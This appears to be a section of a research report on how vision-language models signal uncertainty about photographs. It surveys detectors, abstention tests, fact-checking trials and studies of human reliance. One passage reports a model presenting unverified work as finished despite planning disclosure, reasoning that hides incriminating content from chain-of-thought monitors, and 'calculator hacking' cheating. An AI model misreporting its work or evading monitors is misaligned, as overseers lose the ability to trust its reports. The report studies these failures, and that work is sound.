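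If iron is the answer in two of five replies, and magnesium, zinc and manganese are the answers in one each, the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.92 bits. The entropy is zero if all five replies are the same.

An answer can have zero entropy and still be wrong. All the samples come from the same model, so repeating the question averages out random errors but not a bias they share. A model biased towards four-legged dogs may answer "four" ten times out of ten when the photograph shows a dog with five legs. If a model ignores the photograph and gives iron deficiency a 95% probability based on the words "yellowing leaf" alone, about 19 samples in 20 will be "iron" whatever the leaf looks like.

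*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested text models on questions about common misconceptions that the models had learned. Semantic entropy was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but its score for telling them apart was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Repeating a question without the photograph, as in the experiments with missing images, is a better way to expose a language prior than repeating it with the same photograph.

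Agreement among a model's repeated answers can still be useful where its errors vary. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports scores of 0.756–0.769 for agreement among ten answers on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with images. The paper's own method scored 0.779–0.833 and needed only one answer and one short extra call.

### FaithSCAN and other detectors

*FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, a small program that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether an answer is unfaithful to the image. It combines three kinds of signal: token-level data from the reply, the vision encoder's representation of the picture, and the version of it passed to the language model. The researchers trained the detector on 2,000 answers per dataset that a larger vision-language model had labelled as faithful or not. In samples of 100, people agreed with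 95–99% of the labels.

These are the AUROC values for answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the three models they tested:

| Method | HalLoc-VQA (objects and scenes) | HaloQuest (many false premises) | VQA v2 (general questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| SelfCheckGPT (looks for contradictions between samples) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
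| P(True) (asks the model whether its answer is correct) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| FaithSCAN | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Asking the model to check its answer did better than FaithSCAN on two of the three datasets. Across all three models, FaithSCAN had the highest AUROC in three of nine comparisons, although it was rarely far behind in the others. Semantic entropy did poorly here, which Tong and colleagues attribute to long, detailed answers that are hard to group by meaning.

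The detector also performed poorly on kinds of error it hadn't been trained on. When trained on HalLoc-VQA and tested on HaloQuest, it had an AUROC of 0.41 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which is worse than chance. Training on several datasets raised the figure to 0.75. A company could train such a detector on its own model, but people who use a chat app can't access the internal numbers it needs.

### Fog, darkness and blank images

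A calibrated model should become less confident as a photograph becomes harder to read. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested this with 1,000 photographs and artificial fog. They drew a red box around one object, added fog at eight strengths, and asked which of four things was in the box. In a separate prompt they added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". The table shows the four models that were confident on clear photographs:

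| Model | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, thickest fog | Stated confidence, thickest fog | Chose "I cannot tell", thickest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 25% | 90% | 93% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 24% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% | 31% | 61% | 100% |

In the thickest fog, the models' accuracy was close to chance, yet three of them still gave confidence figures of at least 90%. Stated confidence was almost the same for a plain grey image, which has no bearing on the question. Two of the models still gave 96% and 90% when instructed to give a low number if the image was too unclear.

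The same models nearly always chose "I cannot tell" when they could, so their stated confidence was not a good guide to how they would act. But how often they abstained depended heavily on the wording and form of the question. With a plain "I don't know" as the fifth option, Qwen3-VL-2B abstained on 64% of questions in the thickest fog instead of 93%. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object was a dog, these four models hardly ever abstained and answered "No" to almost everything. A gardener who sends an unreadable photograph and asks "Is this iron deficiency?" could therefore get a confident "no" that is not based on the plant's condition.

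All four models are small. Stated confidence fell furthest in the largest of them, so Fauzan and Surya suggest that it might become more informative in larger models. They also found that the fog in a widely used set of image corruptions was too thin to reduce accuracy by more than five points. Damage that mild is not enough to test whether confidence falls when it should.

Ferdous found a similar pattern when he degraded images in ways that resemble everyday phone photography. Blur, compression, glare and tilting left Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy at 87% or higher, so its steady confidence was mostly justified. When he cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, accuracy fell from 99% to 22% while stated confidence stayed at 87%. Token probabilities were a poor guide to correctness here too, with an AUROC of 0.62.

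He also tried a standard correction that rescales confidence to match the accuracy on clear photographs. The model's confidence on those had been slightly lower than its accuracy, so the correction raised it, turning 87% into about 98%. This increased the calibration error on dark photographs from 65 to 76 points. He recommends a better safeguard, a separate check of image quality before the photograph goes to the model.

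The evidence on commercial models is older and covers models far behind those of late 2026. Ferdous describes a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues that tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. Calibration error grew as noise, blur and compression increased, and the models remained overconfident throughout.

### Whether reasoning helps

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that reasoning made many measures of uncertainty in vision-language models less reliable, even where accuracy rose. They attribute this to the model having already reached a conclusion in its reasoning before it writes the answer. The token probabilities then reflect how well the answer fits that reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is right. Agreement between samples stayed as reliable a measure as before and often became more so, presumably because the model reasons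 afresh for each sample.

A model's stated confidence may barely depend on its reasoning. When Yang and colleagues hid all of a model's reasoning from it before it gave its confidence, its confidence was higher than when they hid three-quarters. They also replaced the model's description of the image with a quite different one. The spread of confidence scores hardly changed in about 40% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82–90% for the version trained with *VL-Calibration*. A larger model trained in the same way had a calibration error of only 8 points, so a model's confidence can match its average accuracy even if the model doesn't assess the particular answer. The tests used mainly mathematical problems. Some of this stability may also be harmless, because a different description isn't always a worse one.

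Results for text-only questions are more favourable. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. A Brier score also falls when a model gets more answers right, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 became better at judging its own accuracy. Newer models didn't always score better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst in the study. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), asking models to criticise their own reasoning improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

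### Photographs that can't answer the question

Research on when a model should abstain draws heavily on VizWiz, a 2018 collection of photographs taken by blind people, with their questions about them. The photographs are often blurred or badly framed, and according to *BLaVe-CoT* (2025), crowd workers found about 28% of the questions difficult to answer. The person asking can't check the reply against the picture, so a confident guess about a medicine label, for example, could do harm.

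VizWiz records whether a question is answerable, but not what is missing when it isn't. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) adds that tests of this kind explicitly ask models to identify unanswerable questions. Such tests measure whether a model can recognise a problem when prompted, not whether it will mention one unprompted.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested both. They took questions about images and long documents and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of a diagram, cropping it or removing a page. These are the results for the 553 image questions, with the share of answerable questions that each model got right, followed by the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstained:

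| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 60.7% / 1.2% | 68.3% / 4.9% | 50.0% / 4.0% |
| Warning about the consequences of errors | 59.7% / 41.7% | 61.8% / 37.2% | 47.3% / 18.2% |
| A second AI agent checks the answer | 38.2% / 82.9% | 53.6% / 61.7% | 36.0% / 56.2% |

Without a warning, the models answered nearly every unanswerable question. The warning helped more than stated penalties did in the experiments on guessing incentives, perhaps because missing evidence is easier to detect than missing knowledge. General step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference under the standard prompt. But when Sonnet 4.5 first had to reason about whether the evidence was available, it answered 64.3% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable ones, the best balance any single model achieved on these questions.

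Agreement between ten samples was a poor way to tell whether an image question could be answered. When Sonnet 4.5 had to abstain unless one answer won a majority, it abstained on only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions and also lost correct answers. Most of the samples evidently gave the same answer even when the picture couldn't support it.

Sonnet 4.5 was also much better at noticing some problems than others. With a warning and step-by-step reasoning, it abstained on 78.5% of questions rewritten to ask for unavailable information, but on only 26.2% of those where part of the picture was masked or cropped away. A damaged picture still contains some usable information, and the model tried to fill in the rest. The close-up of one yellow leaf carries a similar risk because it looks complete but omits the rest of the plant.

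### What caution costs

Based on the published rates, the second agent cut GPT-5's coverage (the share of questions it answered) on the image questions from 97% to about 60%. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from about 62% to 51%, a modest improvement given how many answers were withheld.

The second agent's benefit also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. In the test, GPT-5 lost about 44 right answers and avoided about 160 wrong ones when the second agent was used. If only one question in ten were unanswerable and the same rates applied, it would lose about 130 right answers per thousand questions and avoid about 110 wrong ones. This could be worthwhile for questions about medicine labels but a nuisance for questions about houseplants.

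*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) builds this trade-off into training. It limits how many previously correct answers a model may lose, then seeks the highest rate of correct abstention within that limit. A developer could set a stricter limit for one product than for another.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a good reason to abstain. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) uses two definitions. For VizWiz, a model should abstain if the photograph lacks the information needed to answer. For photographs of food, it should abstain if it fails to recognise the dish, even in ten further attempts. A better camera angle would supply the missing information, but an unrecognised dish needs a better model or a person who knows the dish, so to be useful, the model should tell the user which problem it has.

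### Rewarding abstention for the right reason

A model rewarded only for its final decision may learn to decline without learning to notice what is wrong with the picture. *HumblePRM* (2026) compares this kind of reward with one that grades each step of the reasoning. On 931 questions with ambiguous images, a reply counted only if the model declined and gave insufficient visual evidence as the reason. The model rewarded for each step did so 61.55% of the time, compared with 48.34% for the model rewarded only for its final decision and 48.66% for the model without either kind of training.

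According to the paper, when an image is ambiguous, the outcome alone doesn't show whether a model missed the ambiguity or noticed it and answered anyway. On 1,200 questions with clear images, the two kinds of training produced similar improvements, so the extra abstention doesn't seem to have hurt performance on clear images.

In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model's confidence directly. They show the model each image twice, once intact and once with noise over the important parts. They reward it if its confidence differs between the two versions, and further reward it for being confident when right and unconfident when wrong. Their whole system improved results by 8.8% across four benchmarks, but that figure includes help from a second, expert model.

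### The objection to constant hedging

A model can score well on unanswerable questions by refusing to answer anything. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the open model LLaVA labelled 96.7% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, but it did the same with almost all of the ordinary ones. SmolVLM2, the fifth model in the fog experiment, chose "I cannot tell" for 96% of the clear photographs, although it could identify the object in 85% of them when it had to answer. A model that refuses this often is useless, so any test of abstention needs to include questions that the model should answer.

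If every sentence contains "may" or "possibly", a reader can't use those words to separate the solid claims from the doubtful ones, just as the gardener can't tell which diagnoses to trust when a model states 60% for all of them. A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" under every reply has the same weakness.

But the objection applies to hedging that never varies, and a model can vary its caution within an answer. In the magnesium example, it could state the general rule (95%) plainly, describe the leaves (90%) with little qualification, and keep its caution for the link to this plant (70%). If it also says what would settle the matter, the user knows what to check next. *From Knowing to Abstaining* aims to train models to give this kind of reply, explaining which visual evidence is missing, hidden or too indistinct. *VB* (2026) similarly tests whether models can explain why a photograph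 can't support a claim, and uses small edits to check that their judgement changes only when the evidence does.

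## Reports from systems in everyday use

Developers can examine large numbers of real conversations but publish mostly summary figures. Fact-checkers, journalists and users see far fewer answers, but can publish each one in full.

### How OpenAI monitors live traffic

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on some of ChatGPT's live traffic before releasing it in December 2025. It then ran monitors over large samples of these conversations. A monitor is an AI model that checks another model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) for signs of deception. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. By this measure, OpenAI found that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 was deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.1.

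One category of deception is a final answer that is more confident than the reasoning behind it. Others include fabricated facts or citations, false accounts of what a tool returned, and claims to be working in the background when nothing is running.

Suppose a model's reasoning about the photograph of the yellowing leaf includes "This could be iron or magnesium, and I can't see where the leaf grew." If it then answers "This plant lacks iron", a monitor that compares answers with reasoning should flag the reply. But if the model misreads the photograph in its reasoning and repeats the mistake in its answer with the same confidence, the two match, and the wrong reply can pass.

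The 1.6% also covers all kinds of request together, so the rate for photographs alone could be much higher. As an invented example, suppose photo questions make up 5% of traffic and the model is deceptive in a fifth of its answers to them. Those answers would add one percentage point to the total, and a rate of about 0.6% on everything else would bring it to 1.6%.

Monitors make mistakes too. If one wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies, false alarms would account for more than half of a 1.6% rate of flagged replies. A monitor can also miss deception that doesn't show in the reasoning. In tests with broken tools, OpenAI found cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included a plan to disclose the problem, but its final answer presented unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases.

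This weakness may matter more for newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If a monitor flags a newer model less often, the model may be more honest, or its reasoning may reveal less.

The fall from 7.7% to 1.6% is still encouraging, and the rate also fell from 11.8% to 5.4% on prompts chosen because they had led earlier models to deceive. But GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's test with missing charts, so a model can improve overall while getting worse on one kind of request.

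OpenAI also checks facts in replies to prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use. An AI grader with web access looks for factual errors. GPT-5.2 with browsing switched on had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. Like the web searches that Farrow and colleagues tried, this method can't verify claims about a user's own photograph.

### Forecasts that leave out photographs

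OpenAI also forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grader, GPT-5's reasoning version, label that reply for each type of misbehaviour.
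4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tested the method on four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to reduce.

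The main limitation for this report's subject is that Williams and colleagues left out every conversation with an attached file, because their software couldn't process them. This excluded uploaded spreadsheets and medical records as well as photographs.

The GPT-5.6 card likewise excludes conversations with images from its forecast of disallowed content. Its forecast of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT refers to the same method, so the exclusion appears to apply there too. In that second forecast, OpenAI expected a measure of concealed uncertainty to be 10% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested each category for change at a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories. At that level, up to about one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed, so a 10% drop in a single category is weak evidence of progress.

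The remaining forecast in the GPT-5.6 card covers coding work inside OpenAI. The forecast in the newer GPT-6 Astra card, which simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks, also covers that work. None of these forecasts estimates how often the models mislead someone about a photograph.

User complaints are another source. OpenAI collects past conversations in which users reported a factual error and checks whether a new model makes errors on the same requests. It found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in normal use, because the test consists of cases where earlier models failed. The test also omits errors that no user noticed, such as a plausible but wrong soil pH.

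### Full Fact's trial with misleading images

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began testing AI models in February 2026 on claims its reporters were investigating. Shortly before publishing an article, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. Full Fact assessed the answers and asked the question again after publication to see whether they had changed.

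In the first five months, it identified 39 major errors. Many were about images and videos:

- Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro said that an AI-generated picture of an aeroplane window was real.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.
- ChatGPT took a video game clip of a fighter jet being shot down for real footage of Israeli missile defences.
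- Grok said a traffic jam in Armenia showed people trying to leave Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at a festival in Nevada.

Some of the errors included invented details. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT said the video matched footage from an Israeli news outlet, and gave a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. A reader could easily take such details as a sign that ChatGPT had found the original.

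Many of these questions are harder than they look, because a picture seldom shows when or where it was taken. A model can describe the flames correctly but still need outside evidence to identify the city. The trial therefore tests how well models connect a picture to events, as well as how well they interpret it.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT app, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Both objections have some merit. Asadi and colleagues found that chat apps acknowledged a missing image more often than developer interfaces did. OpenAI also says in the GPT-6 Astra card that its own products include a standard prompt designed to prevent several kinds of deception.

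Some errors may have occurred because the models couldn't open the links to the images. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated image of a political rally, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. These answers are so far from the picture that they may be mirages, or descriptions of an image the model never received, rather than misreadings. They would still be failures, because a model that can't open a link should tell the user.

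Google objected that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a channel that most people don't use. Two of the three Gemini models were from the older 2.5 generation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also made several of the errors. Google also said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But it ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were probably already online. Full Fact had seen models correct their answers by citing its articles, so the retest is weak evidence of how the website would have answered someone who asked on the first day.

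The corrections weren't reliable either. Every model that had been wrong about the aeroplane window got it right after publication, but two Gemini models still gave incorrect information about an AI-generated image of Earth from space. When answering a question about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, Grok withdrew a false quotation and then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

Full Fact reports the number of errors but not the number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its results. Thirty-nine errors would be a 20% error rate for 195 questions but only 4% for 975. Even with a total, the rate would apply to claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, which are probably more misleading than most pictures people ask about.

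### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 on the same photographs

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT's ordinary chat. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major GPT-6.2 upgrade*, the model scored 71.7% for image understanding in OpenAI's internal testing, up from 47.4% for GPT-6. If the score is a simple share of correct answers, failures fell by nearly half, from 52.6% to 28.3%.

A reviewer for TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now* tried both models on personal photographs and an old family record. Both received the same images and prompts, with an instruction to rely on the visual evidence and not to search for more. The results included:

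| Image | GPT-6 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paving and a seagull in Cascais, Portugal | Correct town | Correct town, with much more confidence |
| Rock arch in Biarritz, France | Portugal | Portugal, with western France as an alternative |
| Family at a railway station in 1964 | 1962 | 1962 |
| Pub in Budapest, its walls covered in notes | Could not identify the pub | Suggested Malta |
| Handwritten family record | Detailed transcription | Detailed transcription, with at least 11 differences from GPT-6's |

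The reviewer found GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 surprisingly similar. On the pub photograph, GPT-6.2 did better in one respect and worse in another. It read a small handwritten note that was upside down and at an angle, but it misread the pub's logo and drew a false conclusion about the country, whereas GPT-6 answered that it couldn't tell.

Right-or-wrong grading would score both replies about the pub's location as zero, although an admission of not knowing is better for a user. TechRadar reports OpenAI's scores without saying how the test grades such admissions, so the rise to 71.7% could come from better vision, more frequent guessing, or both.

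The newer model was also more confident about Cascais and a church in Whitby, and was right both times. A few photographs can't show whether its confidence is justified overall, but the reviewer reasonably concluded that greater confidence could cause problems when the model is wrong.

A user can detect some errors by comparing two models. Their transcriptions of the family record disagreed about middle names, surnames and dates of death. At least one model must be wrong at each disagreement, so together they made at least 11 errors. The reviewer couldn't read the original well enough to decide which model was more accurate. The passages where the models agreed could also be wrong, since both models placed the French rock arch in Portugal.

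The name GPT-6 also covers several models. When GPT-6 arrived in chat in October, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got GPT-6 Sol, while free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A comparison made on a Plus account may therefore not hold for a free account.

### A broken dryer and an invented picture

An AI model that can produce images can also invent visual evidence for its own claims. TechRadar's *‘I don't understand how this happens’*, from December 2026, recounts a Reddit user's story about Gemini. The user uploaded a photograph of the inside of a broken dryer and got a confident answer that the heating element had a break. The user couldn't see a break and asked Gemini to mark it with an arrow. Gemini returned a picture with an arrow pointing to a coil that now looked broken.

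This is one user's account, and the article doesn't give the version of Gemini or a repairer's findings. The element may have been faulty, but the edited picture was not evidence of that.

Commenters on Reddit explained that when a user asks for an arrow, an AI image tool often regenerates the entire picture instead of drawing on the original. If they are right, the false evidence came about roughly like this:

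1. Gemini claimed that the heating element was broken.
2. The request for an arrow carried this claim over to the image generator.
3. The generator produced a new picture to fit the request, including a break for the arrow to point at.
4. The new picture matched the claim, so it seemed to confirm it.

The picture matches the claim because the AI made the picture from the claim, so the match is not evidence that the claim is true. A made-up soil pH misleads a reader in a similar way, but an edited photograph is more persuasive because people expect a photograph to show what was in front of the camera. An ordinary drawing program would have added the arrow without changing the rest of the photograph.

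The user can check the claim by looking at the same spot in the original photograph. Asking for the location in words, such as "the third loop from the left", and drawing the arrow by hand also help. If the original shows no break there, the photograph doesn't support the claim. An electrical test of the unplugged element would be better evidence than any photograph, because a break can be too small or well hidden to see.

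TechRadar also advises against prompts such as "Point out what is wrong in this image", which presuppose a fault, much like the prompts in the experiments with false premises. In the dryer case, Gemini itself made the first false or unsupported claim, and the user then asked for an arrow on the assumption that the claim was true.

A journalist's test for Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* shows that image tools can invent a whole scene. The journalist asked both assistants to restore an image:

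| What the journalist sent | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Reported that nothing was attached | Invented pictures |
| A blank white image | Invented pictures | Returned the same white image |

Each assistant handled one case correctly and failed the other, so a user who tried only one case could get the wrong impression of either assistant. The prompt told the models to create an image and ask no questions, which Android Authority suggests contributed to the failures. This instruction discouraged the right reply, as did the demand for a bare number in OpenAI's missing-chart test.

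Few people would be fooled by a scene that an AI tool made from a blank page. A badly faded family photograph is riskier, because the tool has to fill in what the fading removed, and the owner may not remember the faces well enough to notice changes.

### From published failures to a failure rate

One confirmed case is enough to show that a product can fail in a particular way. The number of published cases is a poor guide to how often it fails, because it depends on four things:

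published cases = questions asked × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

The following invented figures describe two assistants, each of which answers a million questions about photographs:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 10% |
| Errors that users notice | 50% | 5% |
| Noticed errors that users report | 1% | 1% |
| Published cases | 50 | 50 |

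Assistant B makes ten times as many errors, but people tell the same number of stories about it because its errors are harder to spot. An invented description of a blank page is obviously wrong and spreads quickly online, while a wrong date of death in a family tree may go unnoticed for years.

Privacy probably affects the count too, because people are less willing to publish their blood tests or bank records than a photograph of a dryer to show that an AI misread them. Errors about health and money may therefore be underrepresented in public reports, although they can do more damage. OpenAI offers explanations of both kinds of data. Since September 2026, according to the company, ChatGPT users have been able to get a personalised explanation of any chart, measurement or record they select in the app's Health tab. In October, OpenAI extended a feature that explains users' connected financial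 accounts to people on free plans in the United States.

An AI can also make a mistake without causing harm. The dryer's owner doubted the claim before acting on it, and TechRadar's reviewer decided to check the family record against other sources. A screenshot can show that an AI misidentified a mushroom, for example, but to show that the mistake injured someone who ate it, an investigator would need the original conversation, evidence that the person relied on the AI's answer, and a medical record of the result.

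Estimating an error rate requires a random sample of conversations about photographs, including those with no complaint, and an independent check of what each photograph showed. Developers have the conversations but often can't make that check, since they can't, for example, visit a user's garden to examine a plant. Outside researchers could contribute if they had suitable data. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were less accurate than those based on OpenAI's private data but still informative. A similar collection for photo questions would need to include the images and users' permission to share them.

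## Trials of how people judge and rely on the explanations

A wrong explanation does less damage if the reader notices the mistake. To measure how often readers notice, researchers take AI answers whose accuracy they already know, show them to people, and record which ones people accept.

Readers show appropriate reliance when they accept an AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this, because it can rise while wrong advice does more harm. In the following invented example, a reader judges 100 cases alone, then judges 100 equally hard cases with an AI:

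| AI's answer | Cases | Reader correct alone | Reader correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 48 | 74 |
| Wrong | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 78 |

With the AI, the reader judges 78 of 100 cases correctly instead of 60. But where the AI's answer is wrong, the reader gets only 4 cases right instead of 12. The AI therefore prevents 26 mistakes and causes 8. If each mistake it causes does more than 3.25 times as much harm as each one it prevents, the reader would be better off without the AI.

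### Radiologists with three kinds of AI advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested AI advice on 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The original challenge is multiple-choice, but the radiologists had to write their own diagnoses.

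The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to a control group without AI advice. The others received advice that GPT-4 had written from the same text and images, in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists)
- a list of five possible diagnoses, the most likely first, each with a short justification (30 radiologists)
- a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis (23 radiologists).

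The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. These were the results:

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | −1.8 to +11.8 |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points | −4.0 to +9.0 |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | +5.3 to +19.2 |

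Only the step-by-step explanations were clearly better than working without AI. They also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues treat these comparisons between formats as their main finding. Some of the published cases may have been in GPT-4's training data, which could exaggerate the benefit of AI advice over no advice. The researchers argue that this would not explain the differences between formats. They tested for memorisation by having GPT-4 continue shortened case descriptions, and found no sign of it.

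More accurate advice may explain part of the result. GPT-4 was right in 16 cases when it explained its steps and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. One more case with correct advice can raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, much of the 7.2-point difference.

To separate the two effects, the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, and the step-by-step format kept its lead. But the lead disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and they are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all of them. If so, the comparison can't show whether explanations help doctors catch errors.

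### When GPT-4 was wrong

Spitzer and colleagues also recorded how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, these figures count only its first diagnosis:

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
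| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise a mistaken diagnosis. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with almost no explanation followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw every step. The number of cases with wrong advice also differed between formats (four for the step-by-step explanations, five for the single diagnosis and seven for the list), and some mistakes may have been easier to spot than others.

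The radiologists also showed little sign of being able to tell a sound explanation from an unsound one. When the step-by-step format gave the right diagnosis but faulty reasoning, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time. They may have recognised the disease on the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning. That does the patient no harm, but it makes a doctor's agreement with a diagnosis weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

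Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diseases discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. Length probably does not explain the difference in accuracy, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189. The radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the differences in accuracy.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group, including those that had its advice. Doctors who reject wrong advice still have to find the right diagnosis themselves, and these doctors also rejected some correct advice. To tell whether the wrong advice did harm, as in the invented example, we would have to compare the radiologists' accuracy on those cases with the control group's.

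The trial took place in late 2025 but used a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models. The researchers expect that lists could become more useful as models improve, since the first diagnosis would be wrong less often. They used written cases instead of live patients and did not measure the consequences of wrong decisions.

### Longer answers and surer wording

Most people who ask an AI about a photograph have less expertise than a radiologist. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how such readers judge explanations by showing 301 people answers to general-knowledge questions and to specialised multiple-choice questions, all without images. Each person saw 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old models.

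People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59–0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75–0.78 on the same task, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

The researchers then varied the explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

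People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at detecting errors with them. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, a difference that could be due to chance. An invented soil pH could gain a reader's trust in the same way, since it lengthens the explanation of a yellow leaf without making the diagnosis more reliable.

Stated confidence strongly affected people's trust, which is useful if the stated confidence matches the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a match by keeping only the judgements in which the wording fitted the model's internal probability. People's estimates then matched the models' accuracy more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

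However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. A warning helps only a reader who has some way to find a better answer. For example, "Probably magnesium deficiency" is useful to a gardener who can look at the rest of the plant or have the soil tested.

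### Readers who cannot see the picture

Some readers have no access to the evidence, and He and colleagues designed their two scores for this situation. Visual fidelity tests whether an explanation matches the picture, and contrastiveness tests whether it rules out the other possible answers.

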